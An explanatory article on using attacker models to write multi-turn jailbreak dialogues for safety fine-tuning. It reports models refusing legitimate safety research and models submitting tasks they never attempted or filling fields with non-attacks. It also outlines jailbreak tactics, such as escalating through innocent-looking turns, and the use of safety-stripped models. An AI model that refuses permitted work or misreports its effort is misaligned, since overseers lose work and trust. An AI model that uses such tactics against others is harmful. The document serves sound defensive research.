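# Choosing an attacker model to write harmful queries for safety training data

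## What does an attacker model do in building safety training data?

Large language models answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary text, but their developers train them to refuse some requests. In this refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with an answer that declines it, and adjusts the model until it declines similar requests too. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the refused help anyway. A multi-turn jailbreak uses several messages that may each look innocent but together lead the model to give help it would refuse if asked directly.

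Training on single questions prepares a model poorly for harmful requests that unfold over several turns. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) noted in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* that the safety datasets of the time consisted mainly of single questions with single answers, and they built a set of multi-turn dialogues. Developers want thousands of these dialogues, more than human testers can comfortably write. So one language model, called the attacker model, plays a user who wants something harmful, and a second model answers. Once any unsafe answers are corrected, the transcript becomes training data. Choosing an attacker model is awkward because refusal training often covers this role too, so a well-safeguarded model may decline to play a malicious user.

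### The roles

The attacker model writes the user's side of the conversation, and the target model answers. The judge model assesses whether the answers are harmful and meet the attacker's goal. Developers later use the finished dialogues to fine-tune the student model, which takes no part in the conversation. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of new examples.

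One model can fill more than one of these roles. Ren and colleagues used WizardLM-2 as the attacker and deepseek-chat as both the target and the writer of the refusals, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as the student.

Each dialogue starts from a seed goal, a harmful request in plain words. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write what follows as a loop. Call the seed goal $x$ and the conversation before turn $t$ $H_{t-1}$. The attacker reads both, along with any earlier verdicts, and writes a message $q_t$. Then

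$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad e_t = \mathcal{E}(r_t, x)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the target, $r_t$ its answer, $\mathcal{E}$ the judge and $e_t$ the verdict. A control rule then decides whether to go on, rewrite the message, return to an earlier turn or stop.

The attacker sees the seed goal $x$ undisguised, usually with an instruction to pursue it. The target sees only the conversation, in which the harmful purpose may stay hidden until late. The attacker's safeguards can therefore detect that purpose much more easily than the target's can, which largely explains how a model can refuse to write an attack that would work on it.

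### One dialogue, start to finish

In this invented example, the seed goal is a fake bank letter that tricks its reader into giving up a password. The scores follow the judge's scale in *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), where 1 is a refusal or an irrelevant answer and 5 is full compliance with the harmful goal.

| Turn | Attacker model writes | Target model answers | Judge model's score | Answer the student model learns to give |
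|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general question about how banks write to customers | A harmless explanation | 1 | The target's answer, unchanged |
| 2 | A question about why customers trust such letters | A harmless explanation | 1 | The target's answer, unchanged |
| 3 | A request that comes too close to the seed goal | A refusal | 1 | The target's answer, unchanged |
| 4 | A milder question on a neighbouring topic | General information | 2 | The target's answer, unchanged |
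| 5 | A request that, in context, amounts to the seed goal | The fraudulent letter | 5 | A new refusal, which replaces the letter |

An attacker model may escalate too fast at, for example, turn 3 of a conversation, meet a refusal and change course. Pipelines differ in how much they let the attacker adapt. Ren and colleagues had the attacker draft the whole conversation beforehand, including the target's likely answers. When sent unchanged to five real targets, those drafts worked on 72.7% of goals on average. Letting the attacker revise its messages in response to the real answers raised the figure to 81.2%. Their method also replaces a refused message with a rewritten one, so the finished dialogue may not show that the target ever refused.

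At turn 5 the judge finds a harmful answer, and a safe one replaces it. Ren and colleagues had the judge locate the first harmful answer and put the refusal there. The refusal's position matters as much as its wording, because if the judge had been too lenient at turn 4 and the "general information" gave away half the letter, the student would learn to produce that half. Judges do disagree by about this much. For one set of attacks on GPT-4o, the success rate was 88% according to human annotators, 82% according to a GPT-4o judge, 60% according to Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 and 94% according to OpenAI's moderation tool.

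### What the student learns from it

Fine-tuning on a dialogue means predicting it piece by piece. For every token (a word or part of one) the student assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and training pushes that probability up. Loss masking leaves chosen parts of the dialogue out of what the student has to predict. In symbols, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

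where $w_i$ is the $i$-th token, $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, and the mask $m_i$ is 1 for text that the student should learn to produce and 0 for text that it should only read.

Masking the user's side sets $m_i = 0$ for all five attacker messages in the table, so the student gets them as context but trains only on the answers. Without a mask, the student would also be trained to write the attack. A stricter mask also covers the target's four surviving answers and leaves only the new refusal to train on. The looser mask trains the student to stay helpful through a harmless opening, but it also trains the student to copy any flaws in the target's answers.

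The attacker's text still matters when it is masked, because the student learns to refuse after these messages. If the messages share an odd habit of phrasing, that habit may become part of what triggers the refusal.

Some pipelines keep the unsafe answer in the data. In *MUSE* (2025), it is paired with a safer rewrite, and the student learns to prefer the rewrite. *TRACE* (2026) describes another student, Red-Queen-Guard, whose developers used 11,200 such pairs. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, supplied the safe answers. This kind of preference training needs the harmful text as a negative example, so the developer has to store it.

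A student trained only on refusals will tend to refuse too much, so developers mix in ordinary conversations. There is no standard ratio. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues used two safety dialogues for each ordinary one, while Ren and colleagues used two ordinary examples for each safety dialogue. Ren and colleagues' attack worked on 78% of goals before fine-tuning and 32% after. Even with the ordinary examples, though, their student's score fell from 58.5 to 52.4 on a programming test and from 77.9 to 73.3 on a school mathematics test.

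That drop from 78% to 32% was measured against the same attack method that produced the training data. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on the same dataset and attacked it with two methods. The method that produced the data succeeded on 21.4% of goals, while their own method, which the model had not been trained on, succeeded on 91.8%. A model can apparently learn to resist one attacker's style without learning much about resisting multi-turn jailbreaks in general, which is the main reason the choice of attacker matters.

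### Completion rate and attack success rate

Completion rate is the share of seed goals for which the attacker produces a usable dialogue instead of refusing or stopping. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 100 harmful goals with Llama-3.3-70B as the attacker and found rates of 16%, 21% and 17% against three targets. At 16%, a developer needs about six seed goals for every usable dialogue.

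An attacker model can refuse at any message in a long conversation, so it may complete far fewer conversations than its refusal rate per message suggests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the attacker's role 25.27% of the time. A model that refused each message independently at that rate would get through five messages about 23% of the time ($0.7473^5$). Real refusals probably cluster on the most harmful goals, so the true figure should be higher, but a modest refusal rate per message can still leave many conversations unfinished.

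Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of seed goals for which the target gives a harmful answer within the allowed attempts. With $N$ seed goals, $C$ completed dialogues and $S$ successes among them,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{S}{N} = \frac{C}{N} \times \frac{S}{C}$$

The first factor is the completion rate, and the second is how often the attacker succeeds once it has agreed to try.

ASR also depends on factors unrelated to the attacker model, such as the judge, as the GPT-4o figures above show, and the budget. In one test by Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, ASR rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of published attacks changed when they held budgets and judges constant, so ASR figures from different papers aren't directly comparable. With both held constant, the way an attack generated its messages explained most of the remaining variation.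 The study compared methods rather than attacker models, so this is only indirect evidence that the choice of model matters.

### Willing is not the same as able

Two attackers given the same 100 seed goals could both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 12% for different reasons. One might complete 95 dialogues and succeed in 12, while the other refuses most of the goals, completes only 15 dialogues, and also succeeds in 12. A developer would need to improve the first attacker's tactics and stop the second from refusing, but couldn't tell this from ASR alone.

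The first case turns up plainly in experiments. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, set several attackers against GPT-4.1 with up to five turns per conversation. A Llama-3.1-8B whose refusals had been removed succeeded on 10.8% of one set of goals and 13.5% of another. A GPT-4o fine-tuned to be unsafe did about as badly. Qwen2.5-14B makes the cleanest comparison because it appears in three versions:

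| Version of Qwen2.5-14B used as attacker | ASR on AdvBench goals | ASR on HarmBench goals |
|---|---|---|
| As released, with attack instructions | about 59% | 60% |
| With refusals removed | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to attack | 90.0% | 91.0% |

The first row is the trained model's scores minus the gains that Bullwinkel and colleagues report. They conclude that removing refusal is "necessary but insufficient" for a good attacker. "Insufficient" looks right, at least for models of this size. I am less sure about "necessary", because the released model did slightly better than the one without refusals.

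The opposite case, a capable attacker that usually refuses, is harder to demonstrate because a refusal contains no attack to grade. The closest example is Qwen3.5-9B in the same experiments. As released, it almost never succeeded, often because it identified the task as adversarial and censored its output. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, it succeeded on 71% to 79% of goals with a single message. Some of that skill was presumably present before training, but the training rewarded commitment and good tactics together, so the experiment doesn't show how much.

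An attacker model that is reluctant to write harmful queries can also look like one that is bad at writing them. The few dialogues that Llama-3.3-70B completed were mostly weak, and Rahman, Rohde and colleagues attribute this to refusal behaviour filtering out the stronger attempts. Completion rate alone would not measure this loss of quality.

### Three kinds of attacker

One option is to prompt a released model to act as the attacker, with its safeguards left in place. The production pipeline in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which makes training data for a safety filter, prompts GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 together, partly for variety and partly because each refuses too many requests on its own.

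Another option is to use a model without safeguards. Outside the large laboratories, this is usually a safety-stripped model, which is an open-weight model with its refusal behaviour removed. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters. A developer with its own models may instead have a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions but never to refuse.

A developer can also train a model for the role. *ADVERSA* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B as a purpose-trained attacker after GPT-4 refused about 85% of attack-writing requests in preliminary tests. The fine-tuned model still sometimes refused or strayed from its objective. Its training examples were all single-turn, while the experiment ran for up to ten rounds. In practice, purpose-trained attackers are hard to distinguish from safety-stripped models, because training a model to attack also weakens its refusals.

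These options can be compared on yield, which completion rate measures, and on strength, which ASR is meant to measure for a fixed target, judge and budget. Realism, meaning how closely the messages resemble those of people who intend harm, needs a separate check, because rewarding an attacker only for success does not train it to write realistically. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a pipeline with a filter to reject attacks that do not look like plausible user conversations. Permission depends on the model's licence or terms of use, which may restrict generating harmful text with it or training another model on its output.

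## Why do many models refuse the role, and how does refusal distort the data?

A model can refuse to play an attacker even if nobody trained it to refuse that role, because the attacker's instructions spell out the harmful seed goal. For example, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to plan a conversation that would lead another model to write a defamatory article about a U.S. president. Llama in effect treated this test as a real attempt to defame someone. It called the plan unethical and potentially illegal, and declined to give a response "that could facilitate harmful activities".

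A model can't tell from the request alone whether it is for red teaming or a real attack. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. A developer can say that this is the purpose, but so can anyone else. A model that always believed the claim would write jailbreaks for anyone who claimed to be a researcher, so refusing isn't obviously a mistake, even though it is inconvenient for a developer who needs the data.

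Safety training can also affect the attacker role directly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single model writes the attacks and learns to answer them safely. In some of the Llama runs, the attacker side began to refuse, which the paper attributes to safety alignment leaking from one role into the other. At least some of these refusals had little to do with how harmful the goal was, since one saved copy declined even to reword a harmless history question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge, while another copy reworded it.

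### Refusal rates in the attacker's role

Few papers measure this, and they don't measure the same thing. The Llama-3.3 and Qwen3 rows below come from Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, the GPT-4 row from *ADVERSA*, and the others from the self-play experiments.

| Attacker model | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Completed 16, 21 and 17 of 100 goals | Three different targets |
| Qwen3 (0.6B, 8B and 32B) | Complied consistently; no rate given | Same pipeline |
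| GPT-4 | Refused about 85% of requests | Preliminary tests, no protocol given |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refused 25.27% of 4,527 requests | Sampled during self-play training |
| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | Refused 7.21% of 4,705 requests | Sampled during self-play training |
| Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B) | Refused 10 of 12,510 requests in total | Sampled during self-play training |

Llama-3.3-70B refused all but 16 to 21 of the 100 goals, depending on whether its target was Llama-3.2-1B, Phi-3.5-mini or Qwen3-8B. With only 100 goals, that difference could easily be chance, so the target seems to have mattered little. Because of these refusals, Llama-3.3-70B's attack success rate could not have passed 21% against any of the three, however skilled its messages. Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, succeeded on 65% of goals on average across the targets in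 the main experiments.

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues report that most of the instruction-tuned models they tried refused, even when the instructions described the task as red teaming, and that only the Qwen3 family complied across the full range of goals. They give figures for just one of the models that refused. They also did not run the experiment that would be most useful here, which is to swap the attacker while holding everything else fixed and measure the completion rate and attack success rate with each attacker.

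The self-play figures are more precise but harder to apply, because training had already changed the models. The paper attributes a drop in Llama's refusals from 25.27% to 7.21% to its method, but the two figures come from different starting models, one of which had lost most of its refusals before training began. Models altered to stop refusing may also still refuse some requests. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried two models advertised as uncensored for *SAGE-RT*, an early pipeline for synthetic safety data, and dropped both because they declined many of the writing tasks.

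Refusal rates differ most clearly between model families. Llama and Qwen2.5 went through the same self-play training, but one refused hundreds of times more often than the other. A developer can't tell whether a model will play the attacker just from knowing that it is open-weight and has about 8B parameters.

### How much does a stated purpose count?

None of those figures covers a frontier model released in 2026. The evidence for newer models comes from related tasks and suggests that a stated purpose does affect some of them, even though they can't verify it.

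*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked models to help with experiments on other AI systems, including experiments designed to cause distress. When the user said that one such experiment was not for research, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51% and Kimi's from 13–18% to 55%. Claiming a good purpose may not reduce refusals as much as denying one increases them, since a model may already assume a decent motive when the user gives none.

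*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, while GPT-5 did not. Most of the refusals were due to the aim of the research. The two models refused to help reduce another model's self-preservation far more than they refused to help improve its mathematics. Sonnet 4.5 also refused some of UK AISI's own work. In one case, it complied after a researcher wrote a file of questions and answers to justify the project, but the Opus preview read the same file and still refused. These are anecdotes about two models, but they suggest that even a good explanation won't always work.

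Some refusals may come from the service around a model rather than the model itself. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put the same protein design questions to 19 models and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They then changed the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation, for five of the models on a smaller set of questions. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals also carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues, who work for a company that does this kind of biology, take this as a sign that the refusals come from the service rather than from case-by-case reasoning. If they are right, rewording the attacker's instructions would do little to reduce refusals on such a service, and running the same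 model through another provider might help more.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports results at the permissive end. Four models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and across 400 runs, any model that refused went ahead after one reminder that the test was authorised. Penetration testing is a familiar, lawful job, and the instructions for it don't have to name a victim or a harm. A seed goal does name the harm, which is probably why calling the work authorised is less effective when a model is asked to write harmful queries. The four models included small and older ones, so their permissiveness may not be a good guide to how a stricter model would behave.

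### Open refusal, stopping midway and apparent compliance

Open refusal is the easiest kind to catch. In Rahman, Rohde and colleagues' pipeline, the attacker must answer in a fixed format, with its next message in a separate field. Llama sometimes returned a paragraph refusing the task instead, which the software could not parse, so the run ended.

The attacker model can also refuse several messages into a dialogue, usually after a harmless opening and before any real attack. If a developer keeps the unfinished dialogue, it gives the student model some training in being helpful but none in refusing.

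Even attackers trained for the job occasionally refuse. The one in *ADVERSA* refused three times in 15 conversations, each time with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target. *ADVERSA* tentatively suggests that Gemini's way of refusing triggered what remained of the attacker's own safeguards, but three refusals are too few to establish this. If it is correct, attackers will tend to stop against the targets that refuse most firmly, and the data will lack the dialogues in which the target resisted most.

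An attacker's refusal also makes the target look safer than it is. *ADVERSA* counts a round as used even when the attacker refuses and the target receives nothing. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in one conversation out of five and against Claude Opus 4.6 in two, but Gemini had received fewer attacks. A developer who overlooked that difference might decide that Gemini needed less safety data.

Apparent compliance is worse because it isn't logged as a failure. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes filled in every field correctly but wrote a message that contained no attack. The two models could then talk at length without any serious attempt at the seed goal. Souly and colleagues saw something similar when models worked unsupervised. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus preview often called the submission tool without having attempted the task, and a pipeline that counts submissions would have included those runs.

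Rahman, Rohde and colleagues say that enforcing the format in software can reduce the unreadable refusals. They also say that extensive prompt engineering reduced the empty messages, but not enough to make the models usable. However, a model that has to fill in the fields can fill them with something harmless, so enforcing the format may turn some open refusals into apparent compliance, which would raise the completion rate without improving the data.

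Weak messages don't prove refusal, however, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers were willing but unsuccessful. In early 30-round tests, the attacker in *ADVERSA* lost track of its goal after about 15 rounds and ended up thanking the target for its insights. *ADVERSA* attributes this to training on single messages, which left the attacker prone to copy the target's polite tone. Giving the attacker harmless goals that need the same persistence, such as coaxing a secret word out of the target, could help tell these cases apart. If it does well on those and poorly on the harmful ones, refusal is the likelier cause.

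Counting refusals by keyword misses all of this. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested how models answer harmful requests, not how they write them. It found that one system, DrugAgent, explicitly refused 8.7% of harmful requests and gave a successful harmful answer to 1.3%, so about nine in ten answers were neither. An attacker's messages can also fall short of the goal without being refusals, so the judge model should compare them with the seed goal before a dialogue counts as complete.

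Keyword counts can miss refusals, and careless logging can record other failures as refusals. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The supposed refusals turned out to be capacity failures at Anthropic's service, and the later version withdraws the figure.

### How small refusal rates become large losses

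*Illustration 1 (invented numbers).* If an attacker writes each of five messages with probability $p$, independently of the others, it finishes the dialogue with probability $p^5$, which is 77% at $p = 0.95$ and 17% at $p = 0.70$.

Retries help a great deal under this assumption. If the pipeline asks up to three times for each message, an attacker with $p = 0.70$ writes a given message with probability $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$ and completes 87% of its dialogues instead of 17%.

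But suppose that the attacker always writes for 70% of the goals and never writes for the other 30%. Its refusal rate on first messages is still 30%, but it now completes 70% of dialogues with or without retries. Real attackers presumably fall somewhere in between, and a developer can estimate roughly where by retrying the refused goals and checking which ones the attacker then writes for.

Some evidence suggests that asking again can work. In the unsupervised tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude models that had refused occasionally took up the task after two or three automatic reminders. Retrying also handles service failures. But the retry loop stops at the first answer that doesn't look like a refusal, so a pipeline with a crude refusal detector will keep asking until it gets either an attack or a convincing imitation of one.

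### Which dialogues go missing

In a second invented illustration, a developer wants equal amounts of data on petty fraud and violent extremism, and prepares 5,000 seed goals for each. The attacker completes 80% of the fraud goals and 16% of the extremism goals. This produces 4,000 dialogues on fraud and 800 on extremism, so the data is 83% fraud and 17% extremism instead of an even split.

In general, if a kind of goal $g$ makes up a share $\pi(g)$ of the seed goals and the attacker completes a fraction $c(g)$ of them, its share of the finished data is

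$$\frac{\pi(g)\,c(g)}{\sum_h \pi(h)\,c(h)}$$

where the sum runs over every kind of goal $h$.

Reweighting partly corrects this by counting each dialogue in proportion to $1/c(g)$. In the example, each extremism dialogue would count five times as much as a fraud dialogue, which would make the mix even again. But the student would still train on only 800 different extremism dialogues, and repeating them makes it more likely to learn their phrasing rather than the pattern behind it. Preparing 25,000 extremism goals instead of 5,000 would be better, since at the same 16% rate they would yield 4,000 distinct dialogues.

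Neither remedy helps if the 16% of goals that the attacker completes differ from the rest, as they probably do. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 extremism goals are fairly mild and the attacker completes 76% of those, but only 1% of the 4,000 severe ones. That gives 760 mild dialogues and 40 severe ones, for the same total of 800. Severe goals drop from 80% of the developer's requests to 5% of the completed dialogues. Their share stays at 5% whether the developer multiplies the whole category by five or adds more goals in the same proportions.

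If the goals were labelled by severity, the developer could weight the severe dialogues separately, but would then rely heavily on 40 examples. If the attacker never writes dialogues for some kind of goal, $c(g)$ is zero, so there are no dialogues to weight and retrying won't produce any. When the attacker appears to comply but softens the dialogue, that dialogue keeps the label of its severe seed goal, so the developer may underestimate the gap.

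It is unclear how much this loss matters, because none of the works discussed here compares a student trained on a complete set of dialogues with one trained on a set that is missing the refused ones. The loss may matter little for direct requests, since the goals that an attacker refuses are often the most blatant, and a student with ordinary refusal training may already decline those. But a student that declines the plain question may still answer it when it arrives in pieces.

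A developer can easily record the completion rate for each category and severity, and keep a list of the goals that never produced a dialogue instead of replacing them with easier ones. Another attacker model can then try those goals. Using several models together, as the pipeline in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* does, fills the gaps only where the models refuse different goals. If they all refuse the same severe goals, the combined data will still lack examples of them.

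## Can a model with its safeguards in place be prompted to play the attacker?

Some can. Two groups have built public datasets of multi-turn jailbreaks using open-weight models as released, without removing the models' refusals or training them to attack. Ren and colleagues made SafeMTData in 2024 with WizardLM-2-8x22B, and Rahman, Jiang and colleagues made XGuard-Train in 2025 with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Commercial models have also played the attacker, but less predictably. Their providers can also filter, change or cut off the service.

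### Two datasets from released models

To build SafeMTData, Ren and colleagues took 600 harmful instructions from an existing safety dataset. That dataset excludes overlaps with HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests they used to test the student. WizardLM-2 planned each conversation and wrote the user's messages, and deepseek-chat, a model on DeepSeek's commercial service, answered them. The researchers aimed for three successful attacks per instruction and collected 1,000 successful dialogues.

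Ren and colleagues don't report how often WizardLM-2 refused, but their totals give a lower bound on its completion rate. If no instruction supplied more than three dialogues, WizardLM-2 must have succeeded on at least 334 of the 600 instructions, so it completed at least 56% of them. Llama-3.3-70B completed only 16% to 21% in a different pipeline. The paper also describes the safety data as 1,680 samples, without explaining why the count differs. If those samples were separate dialogues, the minimum would rise to 93%.

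XGuard-Train is much larger. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues sampled 10,000 harmful requests across 13 categories of risk and made two to five plans for each. Qwen-2.5-32B then wrote the messages and rewrote those that made the target more cautious. The pipeline replaced harmful answers with refusals that explain what is wrong with the request. The paper doesn't include the number of failed or refused attempts, so readers can't calculate a completion rate from it.

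| | SafeMTData (2024) | XGuard-Train (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed goals | 600 | 10,000 |
| Planner | WizardLM-2-8x22B | GPT-4o in the attack tests; not named for the dataset |
| Writer of the messages | WizardLM-2-8x22B | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Targets | deepseek-chat | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Finished data | 1,000 dialogues, or 1,680 samples | 30,695 dialogues |
| Average length | 5.08 turns | 5.10 turns |
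| Students | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Used for fine-tuning | Up to 1,680 samples | 14,000 dialogues |

Both groups fine-tuned for three passes through the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues say that they chose Qwen for its effectiveness, efficiency and low cost. They don't list avoiding refusals as a reason, which fits the self-play experiments described earlier, where Qwen2.5 models refused almost nothing. These two datasets show that some models will play the attacker as released, but such models may not be heavily safeguarded, so the datasets provide little evidence about models with stricter refusal training.

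Qwen was also strong enough to attack the models of its time. With Qwen writing the attacks and up to ten plans per goal, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, and 99.4% against another copy of the attacker, Qwen-2.5-32B. These targets are from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how Qwen-2.5 would do against a frontier model released in 2026.

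### What the data did for the students

Most of the benefit of SafeMTData came from a small part of it. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 samples cut the success rate of ActorBreaker, Ren and colleagues' own attack method, to 34%, and using all 1,680 samples lowered it by only two more points. The student's score on school mathematics fell by 2.4 points with 500 samples and by another 2.2 with 1,680, and its programming score fell by about three points at each step. The programming test has only 164 problems, so each drop represents just five problems, but the mathematics score also fell at both steps. A developer in this position would probably gain more from new goals or new attack methods than from more dialogues of the same kind.

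The training method mattered too. Ren and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which changes how a model represents harmful content internally instead of teaching it to imitate refusals. ActorBreaker succeeded on 28% of goals after circuit breaking with single-turn data and on 16.5% with the multi-turn data. The second figure is about half the attack's success rate after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dialogues. Only the data changed between the two circuit-breaking runs, so they are the paper's best evidence that multi-turn dialogues help.

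Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker in their main attack tests. If they also used it to test the student, as their description implies, then training on dialogues written by WizardLM-2 protected the student against messages written by GPT-4o. The same data gave little protection against X-Teaming, so the student may have overfitted to a method of attack more than to one model's phrasing.

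For XGuard-Train, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues compared student models trained only on ordinary conversations with student models also trained on one of the two safety datasets. This isolates the effect of the safety data better than comparing against the released model would.

| Student and training data | X-Teaming ASR | ActorBreaker ASR | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
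| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary data only | 80.5% | 44.0% | 59% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with SafeMTData | 93.7%* | 8.9% | 57% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with XGuard-Train | 52.2%* | 18.9% | 59% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary data only | 79.2% | 21.4% | 70% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 33% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 63% | 58% |

The asterisks mark results from a larger attack, with 50 plans and ten turns instead of ten plans and seven turns. The Llama student trained on ordinary data faced only the smaller attack. The fall from 80.5% to 52.2% therefore probably understates how much XGuard-Train helped, and the 93.7% doesn't show that SafeMTData made the student worse. The paper's text gives 22.6% for the student trained on XGuard-Train and 49.1% for the one trained on SafeMTData, presumably against the smaller attack.

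In the Qwen rows, which are easier to compare, each dataset worked best against the method that produced it. XGuard-Train roughly halved X-Teaming's success but hardly affected ActorBreaker's, while SafeMTData did the reverse.

XGuard-Train lowered the Qwen student's scores by seven points in mathematics and five in programming, and the Llama student's by four points in programming. SafeMTData more than halved the Qwen student's mathematics score but barely affected the Llama student's. This difference is strange, and a fault in formatting or scoring could produce such a drop, so the drop is weak evidence about the dialogues. Results on single-message attacks were also mixed. On one benchmark, XGuard-Train raised the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 18% for Llama and lowered it from 8.75% to 5.5% for Qwen.

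An outside test is more encouraging. *TRACE* ran seven multi-turn methods on 120 goals against X-Guard, the student that Rahman, Jiang and colleagues trained on XGuard-Train. The methods succeeded on 44.4% of goals on average, compared with 74.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without extra training. The success rate of X-Teaming fell by 32.5 points, from 90.8% to 58.3%. The average for the other six methods fell by 30.1 points, from 72.2% to 42.1%, so the protection carried over to them almost in full even though XGuard-Train contains none of their dialogues.

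This result is better than SafeMTData would suggest. The variety of the plans behind XGuard-Train may explain some of the difference, although the two datasets also differ greatly in size. The protection was uneven, and a method called Chain-of-Attacks still succeeded on 79.2% of goals after the training. X-Guard also refused more harmless requests than the untrained model. On one set of sensitive but safe questions, the share it fully answered fell from 93.2% to 83.3%, though on another set the drop was only about one point.

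### What newer pipelines use

The 2026 pipelines that prompt a released model often use Qwen3. To build its training data, *TRACE* had Qwen3-32B attack Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and had GPT-4o attack GPT-OSS-120B. It ran five published attack methods with these pairs, partly to vary the attacker's strength, and collected 4,000 dialogues.

The resulting student did much better than X-Guard. The seven methods succeeded against it on 14.5% of goals on average. It still fully answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless requests, about the same as before training. Two of the seven methods had contributed nothing to the training data, but their success rates still fell, from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%.

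The attackers are only part of the reason the student in *TRACE* became more robust. The student also writes out an assessment of the whole conversation before it answers, and it went through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone left the average at 29.0%. *TRACE* shows that a developer can produce a much more robust student without a safety-stripped or purpose-trained attacker. It didn't try other attackers, so it doesn't show that Qwen3 and GPT-4o were the best choice.

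Rahman, Rohde and colleagues also chose Qwen3. Relying on one model family has two weaknesses: its next release could have stricter refusal training, and its typical phrasing will appear in the data of everyone who uses it. *GPT-Red* avoids this dependence by training its own attacker.

Older data also stays in use. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a system for detecting jailbreaks early. Its main test set is XGuard-Train, a 2025 dataset for which Qwen-2.5 wrote messages, so those messages affect the system's measured performance.

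### Commercial models as attackers

GPT-4o has played the attacker repeatedly. In Ren and colleagues' main tests, it planned the conversations, wrote the messages and revised them when the target refused. It succeeded on 84.5% of goals against another copy of GPT-4o, 78.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60.0% against o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

Their method may have made the model less likely to refuse the attacker role. It builds a conversation out of questions that each look ordinary, and Llama Guard 2 rated those questions as much less likely to be unsafe than the plain seed goals. A model that refuses to write an openly harmful question may still write five ordinary ones, even though it has been given the goal they lead to.

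GPT-4 refused most attack-writing requests for *ADVERSA*, but GPT-4o-mini wrote synthetic attack examples that the same project used to train its own attacker model. The two models may differ in how readily they refuse, or the tasks may differ, since rewording a listed goal is a smaller request than pursuing it through a conversation. *ADVERSA* gives no refusal rate for GPT-4o-mini, so the two explanations can't be told apart.

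*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Scale AI, 2025) reported that refusal-trained models could be prompted to act as attackers. The best attacker succeeded on 93% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o.

All of this concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and a developer can't assume that their successors will cooperate as much. The pipeline in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* uses GPT-5, but only alongside two other models. In *TRACE*, published in August 2026, the commercial attacker is still GPT-4o. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 only annotated the finished dialogues, identifying signs of manipulation and deciding where the student should decline. A strict model may accept that work more readily because it means recognising an attack instead of writing one.

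### Planning with one model and writing with another

A developer can split the attacker role between two models, with a strong model planning the conversation and a cheaper or more compliant one writing the messages. In attack tests by Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o produced plans, each with a character for the user to play, a setting and an outline of the turns. Qwen-2.5-32B then wrote each message from the relevant step of the plan and the conversation so far. GPT-4o also served as the judge, and Qwen rewrote a message when the judge's score fell.

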